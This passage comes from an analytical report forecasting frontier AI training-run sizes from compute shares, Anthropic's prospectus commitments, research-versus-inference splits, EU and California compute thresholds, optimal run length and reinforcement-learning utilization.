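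Convergence will probably come well before the leaders reach 84%. Google and Meta, for example, are unlikely to give up most of the compute behind their advertising businesses. If other users keep half of the world's compute, the leaders in the table reach their limit early in the fourth year. Growth by other frontier developers uses up the available compute even faster. At the end of 2025, the five fleets already made up 38% of the total. If they all kept growing at these rates, they would need the entire world's compute in less than three and a half years.

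Anthropic's planned growth slows after 2026. Its capacity would grow 3.6-fold in 2026, from 1.4 to 5 gigawatts, then 1.9-fold in 2027, to 9.5 gigawatts, and 1.6-fold in 2028, to 15 gigawatts. If compute per watt in new chips improves by a third each year, Anthropic's fleet, measured in H100e, would grow about 2.4-fold in 2027 and 1.9-fold in 2028. World compute growing 2.5-fold a year would match or outpace that. OpenAI expected capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its fleet would grow about 2.7-fold that year, only slightly faster than world compute.

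Companies often revise such plans up or down. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). But it discussed revising its expectations for 2027 after candidates who favored limits on data centers won in the November US elections, according to *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (Radar Digital, 2026).

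### Revenue and long-term commitments

A developer can keep increasing its share only if it can pay for the compute. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, 47% higher than in the second. At that pace, revenue would more than quadruple in a year, enough to pay for a fast-growing fleet of chips. But compute costs rose by 77%, which brought them from 48% of revenue to 58%. Revenue also grew by fewer dollars than in the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slower quarter partly to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models and expects growth to pick up again, but one quarter is too little evidence to tell whether it will.

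Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has promised to pay for compute years in advance, while its customers can leave at any time. A slowdown would hurt because Anthropic could lose revenue much more easily than it could cut costs.

The details of those promises became public when Anthropic prepared to sell shares. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. The amended version of November 10 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The terms for the three big cloud companies in the table come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), and the SpaceX total comes from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567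 billion on compute* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
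| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 through 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period |

The SpaceX leases are Anthropic's least secure capacity. The May agreement costs $1.25 billion a month, and later capacity brings the total to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March 2027 on the other, so Anthropic could lose all of this capacity by the end of May 2027. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop it first as cheaper long-term capacity arrives. If that happens, some of the new chips will replace rented ones, so Anthropic's share will rise by less than the full capacity in its new contracts would add.

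Anthropic can probably pay the $70.7 billion it owes in the twelve months after September 2026. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it raised about $81 billion more in November by selling shares.

But the contracts Anthropic has signed so far wouldn't preserve its share through 2030. If world compute grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 40% more compute each year, a developer must increase its spending about 1.8-fold a year to keep the same share. Starting from $70.7 billion, its spending would total about $840 billion over four years. Anthropic's obligations through the end of 2030 are $451.6 billion. It will surely sign more contracts, but whether it can afford enough of them depends on revenue it hasn't yet earned.

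Some suppliers need financing too. In the November 2 version of the prospectus, about $213.8 billion of the commitments depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding money or a site, or came with termination rights. Nick Patience noted that Anthropic could end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which had missed a deadline to lease a site. Up to $44.6 billion of capacity from another cloud company, Nscale, depended on financing it had not yet found. CoreWeave, a larger cloud company, was already paying around 15% on its unsecured bonds. Almost all of the conditional spending falls after September 2027, so financing trouble would mostly reduce Anthropic's share in 2028 and later.

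### Competition for the remaining chips

Cloud customers hold long contracts for much of the compute that the leading developers don't use, and prices have risen as more buyers compete for the rest. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. Google, already the largest owner of AI compute, announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and it is also renting compute from SpaceX. Meta has signed large cloud contracts as well. This competition can increase frontier developers' combined share of compute while limiting each developer's share, and the size of the largest training run depends on a single developer's share.

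Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could also reduce the leading developers' share of compute. Anthropic gets revenue it can spend on more compute when a cloud company runs Claude, but the revenue and the chips go elsewhere if the company runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's. Epoch AI thinks demand for open-weight models may be surging and judges them not far behind in quality, but there is no good count of how much compute they use. If customers instead come to prefer the best closed models, especially for long tasks with many steps, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably gain share.

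Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic while supplying its compute. The prospectus warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. For example, DeepMind cannot use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic. Signed contracts limit how far the suppliers can favor their own labs, but they have more freedom when a contract comes up for renewal or Anthropic wants extra capacity. All three also gain when Anthropic grows, because they have invested in it and use its models. To depend less on these suppliers, Anthropic has started to lease chips in dedicated data centers that its partners will run, for $125.2 billion over five years.

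If OpenAI's share kept growing by a third each year, it would rise from 11% at the end of 2025 to 46% at the end of 2030. The companies' plans and the cost of keeping up with growth in the world's AI compute make that unlikely. If the largest developer has a share of 13% to 16% at the end of 2026 and gains more slowly after that, it would have around 20% to 25% in 2030. That share could be as low as 12% if the developer's revenue is lower than expected or rivals outbid it, or as high as 35% if one company pulls far ahead.

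## How developers divide compute between serving users and research

A developer with a million H100e cannot use them all for one training run, because some are needed to serve customers. The first division of a fleet is therefore between serving customers and research, which includes experiments, data generation and training. If serving customers takes half the fleet, a training run can use at most 50% of it at any one time, unless the developer moves chips from serving to training.

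Much research compute is spent on inference, which means running a trained model. For example, a developer's engineers use its model to write code, and the model generates practice problems for training the next one. No customer pays for this use, and published figures for "inference" usually cover only serving customers.

### The split by company and year

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute and $1.8 billion on inference for customers, according to Epoch AI. This estimate is based on press reports that listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a research cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. With three years, the total for research and training would be $6 billion. The reports drew on documents that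 OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The inference figure is plausible given OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion, since it means that serving customers cost about half of what they paid.

Epoch AI infers from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research in 2025. Its cloud bill that year was $16.3 billion, so it spent about $8 billion on each. Spending on serving users had grown about 4.5-fold in a year, while spending on research had grown only 1.6-fold.

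Anthropic spent more on compute for research than on compute for serving users in 2025. Epoch AI counts the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models as research compute. It estimates the compute for serving users from a reported gross margin of 40%, which means that the direct costs of providing the service were 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion. This estimate may be a little high because direct costs can include items other than compute, such as payment processing.

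| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than $3.0 billion | probably about two-thirds |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
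| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, and their figures come from the documents they had to publish. Both had little revenue ($53 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai) and were training models mainly for customers they didn't have yet.

Anthropic's $2.7 billion includes compute for models that cloud companies host, while OpenAI's figures do not. That compute is a tenth of Anthropic's total, and Anthropic may not be able to reassign it. Excluding it, research took about 67% of Anthropic's compute.

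### What company accounts reveal

The prospectuses that Anthropic and SpaceX filed in 2026 are better evidence than leaked figures, but neither gives a complete split. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on "compute and infrastructure" in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That figure includes both serving customers and research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of it went to research and development, and that an estimated share of less than a third went to serving Claude customers.

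The same prospectus reports an 85% margin, highlighted in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, that provides a rough check. If the margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, serving them cost 15% of $16.3 billion, or about $2.4 billion. That is 27% of the compute bill, which fits Downing's account. But companies define margins differently, and may, for example, count the cost of serving free users as marketing.

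The rise in Anthropic's compute costs relative to its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 doesn't show the split either. Sacra, a research firm that covers technology companies, notes that the compute costs in this ratio include spending beyond serving customers. Expanding research therefore raises a developer's costs relative to revenue even if every customer is as profitable as before. Costs also rise when chips become more expensive, as Anthropic's short-term compute did that quarter.

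A developer's split of spending can differ from its split of chips. The short-term compute was about half of Anthropic's bill for the quarter but, at the prices estimated earlier, only a fifth to a quarter of its fleet. If Anthropic served customers with only the short-term compute, and all of it, then serving them took about half of the spending but only about a quarter of the chips.

SpaceX's expenses suggest that research took most of its AI lab's compute, but they don't support a precise share. Epoch AI found that the company's "infrastructure and cloud computing" expenses rose in 2025 by $1.44 billion for research and development and by $412 million in cost of revenue. Research accounted for 78% of that increase, but its share of the total may differ. The 78% also leaves out depreciation of the chips SpaceX owns, which rose by another $1.67 billion. And the cost of revenue includes running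 the social network X, which SpaceX reports together with its AI lab.

These categories don't separate out the compute used for the largest training run. Research and development includes both final training runs and experiments, and experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

### Why training and inference might cost about the same

In early 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, which is about 36 trillion a year. At the time, developers were training models on around 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. Training a model therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens, close to what OpenAI generated in a year. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that this similarity was not a coincidence.

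A developer can often make a model perform better by using more compute to train it or more each time it runs. For example, a smaller model trained on more data can match a larger one and takes less compute to run. A developer can also use less compute on training and let a weaker model try each problem several times. If a developer uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference, and can cut inference tenfold by using ten times as much on training, it will use 10 units on each, reducing the total from 101 to 20 with no loss of performance.

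In symbols, let *T* be training compute and *I* the inference compute for all the model's customers. Suppose performance stays the same when the developer multiplies *T* by 10<sup>β</sup> and divides *I* by 10<sup>α</sup>. The total *T* + *I* is then lowest when:

**α × I = β × T, so training's share of the total is α ÷ (α + β)**

Increasing training compute by 1% reduces the compute needed for inference by α/β percent. The developer should train more if this saves more compute than the extra training uses, and less if it saves less. Total compute is lowest when the two amounts are equal. If α and β are the same, that means splitting compute evenly between training and inference.

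If a tenfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, then α is 2, β is 1, and training should take two-thirds of the total. Epoch AI works through this case with a developer that initially uses 150 units of compute for training and 150 for inference. The allocations in the three rows below all give the same performance.

| Training | Inference | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 300 |
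| 189 | 94 | 283 |
| 300 | 37.5 | 337.5 |

The row that uses the least compute has twice as much training as inference, as the formula predicts, but it saves only about 6% compared with an even split. If the best split were even, a developer with a 60/40 split would waste only 2% of its compute, while one with a 95/5 split would waste more than half. Saving compute is therefore a strong reason to avoid extreme splits but a weak reason to prefer 50/50 to 60/40.

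Estimates of α and β come from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, which Epoch AI summarizes. Training a smaller model on more data can reduce inference compute by up to 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in exchange for 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute. If that ratio held throughout, the best share of compute for training would be 37%. For repeated attempts at a problem, the best share would be 59% if answers are hard to check and 67% if they are easy to check. These figures use each technique's average ratio over its whole range, which may differ from the ratio at a developer's actual split.

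### Reasoning models and agents

The calculation assumes one model, a fixed standard of performance and a known number of customers. Developers don't know how many customers they will have, and they are trying to beat their rivals' models, not to reach a fixed standard with as little compute as possible.

Developers also pay for training before customers arrive, so training gets 80% of total compute in Epoch AI's 2024 example, where training compute grows fourfold a year. With 1.5-fold growth, it would get 60%. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in 2024 and about $8 billion on serving customers in 2025, partly with models from the 2024 research. The two amounts are close enough to fit the argument, but they are weak evidence for it because the 2024 research also went into later models.

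Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, make the trade-off more important. A developer can have a model write more steps instead of training a larger one, which uses more inference compute per answer. It can also train the model to reach the answer in fewer steps. In much of that training, the model attempts problems and is rewarded for successful attempts. The chips mostly generate text, as they would for a customer, but this compute counts as research.

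Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, probably shift more compute toward inference. R&D World reports that agentic models need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as standard chatbots. It also cites a projection by the market research firm Gartner that running a model with a trillion parameters will cost over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. Together, those figures imply that an agent's task in 2030 will cost at most 0.5 to 3 times as much as a chatbot's task did in 2025. Total inference then depends mostly on how many tasks customers give agents, and that number will probably grow as agents improve.

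More training can replace only part of an agent's inference. An agent that repairs a large program has to read much of the code and run the tests, however well its developer trained it. Extra inference can replace much of the training if the agent can easily check its work, as with software tests, but far less if only an expert can judge the result. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may exhaust the techniques for saving inference. If they do, inference could take most of the compute even for a developer that minimizes its costs.

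### What moves the split

A developer's supply of chips is nearly fixed over a few weeks, so when customers use more computing, less remains for research. Most of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from the tokens that customers used, and a smaller part came from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Its customers' demand can therefore change quickly. A sudden drop in use would free chips for research at first, but it would also leave less money for more chips.

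A developer that relies on revenue to pay for its compute must use a minimum share of that compute to serve customers. If it keeps a fraction *m* of its revenue after paying for the compute that serves customers, that compute must make up at least 1 − *m* of its compute bill for revenue to cover the whole bill. At OpenAI's margin of about 50% in 2024, the minimum was about half, but only 26% of its compute served customers, so investors had to pay for much of the research. If less than a third of Anthropic's compute served customers in the first half of 2026, its margin by this measure was above 80%. At that margin, its revenue could cover the compute bill with less than a fifth of its compute serving customers, though it would need a larger share to pay its staff as well.

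OpenAI devotes a larger share of its compute to serving users than Anthropic does, probably in part because it has many free users. They don't pay for the compute they use, although some later subscribe.

Demand also varies over the day. A developer with 1 million H100e might have customers who need 500,000 at the busiest hour but only 350,000 on average. Reserving 500,000 for customers around the clock would leave 500,000 for research, while reassigning every spare chip would raise research's average to 650,000, or 30% more. A large training run can't easily use chips that return to serving customers every morning, but many experiments and much data generation can. Moving that work to the spare chips frees other chips for the training run. If a developer has customers in many time zones, demand varies less over the day, so there are fewer spare chips to reassign.

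General-purpose chips are the easiest to reassign. When Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 campus in May 2026, which xAI had built for its own models, it planned to start running Claude there for customers within days, according to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, quoted in Techopedia. Moving chips from inference to training can be harder. A chip designed for inference may have fast memory but relatively slow arithmetic, and a small site near customers may lack the fast links that training needs. As developers install more specialized chips, they will find it harder to move capacity into a large run. A developer might use half its fleet for customers on average but be unable to switch any of that half to training, even for a month.

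### Whether customers crowd out training or pay for it

The share of OpenAI's compute used for research fell from 74% to about 50% in one year, which supports the worry that customers will crowd out research. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, expects the share of Anthropic's compute that earns revenue to rise too. If agents keep attracting paying customers, a developer with large bills has an obvious reason to use extra chips to serve them, because that brings in money immediately, while using the chips for training may bring in nothing for a year.

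But research compute can still grow when its share of the fleet falls, if the fleet grows enough. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. If we apply each year's split to the fleet at the end of that year, OpenAI's research compute grew 3.1-fold, from about 280,000 to 870,000 H100e, which is about as fast as the world's compute grew. If a fleet that was split evenly between research and serving customers tripled in size, research compute would shrink only if the share serving customers rose above 83%.

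Anthropic's accounts show revenue paying for research. In the first half of 2025, its revenue of $1.16 billion covered only half of its compute bill. By the first half of 2026, revenue had grown 14-fold, to $16.3 billion, while the bill had grown less than fourfold. If research got 60% of the bill in the first period and two-thirds in the second, research spending would have roughly quadrupled, from $1.4 billion to $6 billion. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. According to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, and OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. Investors alone probably could not have kept funding that growth.

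As developers gain customers, they have another reason to train more, because extra training can reduce the compute needed for each answer and that saving applies to more answers. If α and β are equal and the number of answers rises tenfold, the amount of training that minimizes total compute rises by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. More customers can therefore make a larger run worthwhile as well as affordable, as long as the techniques for saving inference compute still work.

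Competition also gives developers a reason to reserve compute for research. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A developer that cut research to serve current customers might struggle to keep them once a competitor released a better model.

Serving users is therefore most likely to crowd out research over a few months, when demand can rise faster than a developer can install chips. Over several years, revenue from users probably adds more compute to research than serving them takes away, provided the developer can buy more chips and earns a good margin. For estimating the largest run, it is reasonable to assume that research gets 50% to 67% of a leading developer's compute in 2026. Agents and slower growth will probably reduce that share, so a fair central guess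 for 2030 is about 50%, with a range of 35% to 65%.

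## What counts as one training run and how long it can last

A leading developer uses perhaps half to two-thirds of its compute for research, but most of that goes to work outside the training run that produces a finished model. Forecasters therefore need a rule for what counts as part of the run. Different rules can give run sizes that differ several-fold for the same model.

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict enormous amounts of text and other data, which produces a base model. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and solves problems. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) define the final training run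 as pretraining and post-training together, excluding the experiments that came before. If a developer releases both a base model and a post-trained version of it, Denain and Wu count the pretraining only once.

### Where the boundary is unclear

The Chinese developer DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training its existing model V3. The size of R1's training run could mean the compute used for post-training alone, or it could also include the compute used to train V3. Epoch AI counts both, which gives a better idea of what R1 can do. But the total doesn't show how much compute went to each kind of training, and Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that a FLOP of reasoning training can add a different amount of capability than a FLOP of pretraining.

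When a developer starts from a published base model, Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in the run size but leaves its training time out of the run length. If pretraining took 90 days and later RL took 30, dividing the total compute by the recorded 30 days would greatly overestimate the number of chips.

RL also raises the question of what compute to count, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts instead of changing parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, uses the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP and training on it took about 10<sup>11</sup>, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. The study would include all of it, because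 the games were useful mainly to the version of the program that played them.

Synthetic data, or training data generated by a model, is more contentious. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate data that could train any model, just as the effort behind an ordinary dataset isn't counted. The European Commission decided to count the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

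A developer can also train a large "teacher" model and then distill it by training a smaller "student" model to imitate it. The European Commission does not count the teacher's training compute in the student's total. This makes sense for describing the student, but the teacher may be the developer's largest run even if customers never use it. Meta used Llama 4 Behemoth to teach smaller models while Behemoth was still in training. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of Behemoth's training compute was 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released the year before.

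A newer model may also come from a smaller run than an older one. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Several releases can share one pretraining run. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model for this reason when it projects how many models will exceed a given size. The EU takes a similar view of a developer's own releases, but another company that modifies the model can become responsible for the result as a new provider. The usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

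Abandoned runs do not count if the developer discards the parameters and keeps only the lessons. If the developer restarts from a saved copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, the training up to that checkpoint should count because it contributes to the final model.

### The same project under different rules

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model that it never releases, uses it to generate private training data, abandons a first attempt at training a student model, and then trains the student model it releases. The amounts below are invented and are in units of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

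| Work | Pretraining only | Epoch AI's rule | EU rule | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | | | | 20 |
| Writing private data for the student | | | 3 | 3 |
| Abandoned first attempt | | | | 5 |
| Pretraining the student | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| RL on the student, including its attempts | | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **6** | **9** | **12** | **37** |

The whole project's total is about six times the pretraining figure. If the developer later spends another 2 units on RL and releases an improved student, the EU total rises to 14. Epoch AI would give the new release a figure of 11 but would not count a second run.

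Epoch AI's rule best fits the formula because it covers the work that occupies chips from the start of pretraining to the end of post-training. A forecaster should still treat the teacher's training as a separate run. At 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, it is the largest run in this example and more than twice the size of the student's run.

### The legal thresholds in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data and to train any existing parameters that the developer starts from or merges into the model. Developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of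 auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts during RL.

A developer has to estimate the total before pretraining starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The rules allow the estimate to be off by up to 30%. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

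California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the EU guidelines, it has no detailed list of what to include, and it doesn't mention synthetic data. The student in the example used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP without the teacher's data and 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> with it, so California's law would cover the model only if that data counts.

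In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine how a capable model could stay below a compute threshold. A developer could fine-tune or distill an existing model, expand a smaller one, or use more compute at inference. These cases matter mostly for models near the threshold. The example run in the first section, which delivered 3.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> useful FLOP per second, would pass the EU threshold in less than nine hours and California's in less than four days.

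Even with an agreed rule, estimates of training compute differ. Erben and colleagues compared 23 estimates based on parameters and tokens with estimates based on chips and time, and found that the two methods differed by about 1.4-fold on average. A reported gap of 20% between two models' training compute could therefore come from the estimation methods alone.

### How much longer runs have become

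Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models released since 2020 has grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate uses 38 models that were among the five largest when released and whose training time was known or could be estimated.

Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. This figure comes from a somewhat different set of models, in which Epoch AI found that run length grew 1.53-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. These factors multiply, so each one's share of the growth is proportional to its logarithm, and the logarithm of 1.53 is about 33% of the sum of the three logarithms.

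If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year while run length grows 1.4-fold, the other factors together grow threefold a year. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth slows from 4.2-fold to threefold a year unless developers add chips faster.

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report from EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, puts GPT-4's training run at 90 to 100 days, Llama 3.1 405B's at 90 and Grok-3's at perhaps 120. Falcon-180B had the longest disclosed run among recent large models, at 180 days.

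### Why runs beyond nine months may not pay

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to run, but by waiting, the developer can buy better chips and use better algorithms, which need less compute for the same result.

Let *L* be the run length in years and *g* the combined yearly growth rate of what a dollar of chips can do and what a FLOP can achieve. For a fixed finishing date:

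**useful result = constant × *L* × e<sup>−*gL*</sup>, which is largest when *L* = 1 ÷ *g***

Epoch AI later updated the inputs, estimating that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and that algorithms improve threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. The natural logarithms of 1.35 and 3 are 0.30 and 1.10, so *g* is 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the 1.4-fold trend, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

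At these rates, chips and algorithms together improve by about 12% a month. A developer planning a three-month run can gain 33% more training time by starting a month earlier, while giving up about 12% in improvements. For an 8.6-month run, an extra month adds only about 12% more training time, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

The formula also gives the cost of choosing a different length:

| Run length | Useful result, compared with the best length |
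|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A run of six months to a year is nearly as good as one of the optimal length. A developer could finish almost three months sooner and lose only 6%, so even mild pressure from competitors would favor the shorter run. The limit applies to a run's usefulness, not its total computation. On the same chips, a 12-month run still performs more FLOP than a nine-month run, even if it produces a slightly worse model.

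### Weak points in the argument

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critique based on work from 2023, tested the theory on 95 past runs. On average, the chips were about two and a half years behind the newest available, so developers were evidently not timing their runs to get the latest hardware. New chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months often doesn't get the developer a better chip. According to the critique, a developer can also keep using its chips after a run ends, which makes a short run on many chips cheaper than the theory implies.

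However, no run in the data lasted longer than six months, which is consistent with a limit of about nine months. In a reply, Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of releasing late, but it still expected runs to last no longer than about a year.

The result depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. Common estimates cluster around threefold to fourfold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) disputes them. The result also depends on how fast the developer's fleet grows. Epoch AI left growing budgets out of its 8.6-month figure, reasoning that developers can add new chips during a run. But an extension by Sevilla and colleagues, added in May 2026, shows that if the developer must choose its algorithms at the beginning, growing budgets still favor later starts because more of the chips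 arrive later.

Continuous training is a deeper challenge to the theory. A reader of *The longest training run* commented that developers regularly save checkpoints and can resume from them with better methods. If a developer can keep improving an old model, starting early is less of a disadvantage. If each new algorithm helps only the training done after the developer adopts it, maximizing the useful result limits the run to about 17 months.

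The table recalculates the limit, starting from Epoch AI's inputs and changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best run length |
|---|---|
| Chips improve 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold | 8.6 months |
| Algorithms improve only twofold a year | 12 months |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 5.7 months |
| The developer uses the same chips whenever it starts | 11 months |
| The budget grows 2.8-fold a year and new chips join during the run | 6.6 months |
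| The developer can adopt new algorithms during the run | 17 months |

Nine months is therefore a reasonable guide but not a strict limit. Continuous training also makes run length harder to define. A developer might pretrain a base model for four months and then improve it with RL for a year, releasing a new version every few months. The size of each release is the total compute used to train it, including all earlier stages. The forecaster should estimate each stage separately and add the results, because the number of chips and the utilization can differ greatly between stages.

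### Run lengths in 2026 and later

The leading models of 2026 provide little evidence on whether training runs are still getting longer. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but the lengths of their training runs are apparently not public. Frequent releases don't show how long runs last either, because several versions can share a base model and a developer can start one run before another ends.

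If frontier runs lasted about 100 days in early 2025 and kept growing 1.4-fold a year, they would last about 190 days by the end of 2026. EPRI expects slower growth of 10% to 20% a year because companies are rushing to match their rivals' releases. At 15% a year, runs would last about 130 days at the end of 2026 and 200 days in 2030.

EPRI's path seems the better central guess, because a developer loses little by stopping before nine months. A plausible range for 2030 is 100 to 270 days. Runs would be near the low end if competition stopped them from getting longer, and near the high end if developers trained up to the nine-month limit. Lengthening runs from 130 to 200 days would make the largest run only about 1.5 times larger over four years, whereas 1.4-fold annual growth would have made it almost four times larger.

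### Utilization and reinforcement learning

Typical estimates of utilization, such as the 30% to 50% given earlier, come mainly from pretraining, which uses the chips efficiently. Each chip processes many tokens at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the model's parameters from memory.

RL uses the chips less efficiently. The model generates each attempt at a problem one token at a time, and the chips must read the parameters again for each new token. Processing many attempts together helps, but long attempts take up more memory, so fewer fit at once. Chips may also wait for the slowest attempts, which can take much longer than the others, or for software tests to check the results. Developers can reduce the waiting by generating new attempts while the training chips process earlier ones, and can even run the two jobs at different sites.

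Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining in their study of Chinese developers. That is lower than usual because those developers used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. For RL, the study gives 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. This inconsistency suggests that outsiders know little about RL's efficiency.

Such low utilization can shrink a run considerably. Suppose pretraining reaches 40% utilization and RL reaches 10%. If RL takes a fifth of the run's chip time, the average is 34%. If it takes half, the average falls to 25%. If RL does as much arithmetic as pretraining, it takes 80% of the chip time and the average is 16%. The run is then 40% as large as one that used the same chip time entirely for pretraining.

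Pretraining may become somewhat more efficient. Among 22 models with known utilization, Epoch AI found a slight upward trend of about 1.1-fold a year. More RL could easily cancel that gain. A reasonable figure for average utilization over a whole run is about 30% in 2026, with a range of 20% to 40%. For 2030, 25% is a fair central guess, with a range of 15% to 40%.

These values assume 8-bit training, to match the peak speed in the formula. Most models that EPRI considered in 2025 were trained at 16 bits, although DeepSeek and Nvidia had already done some training at 8 bits. For a 16-bit run, the utilization values would be half those above.

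## How much research compute goes into the largest run

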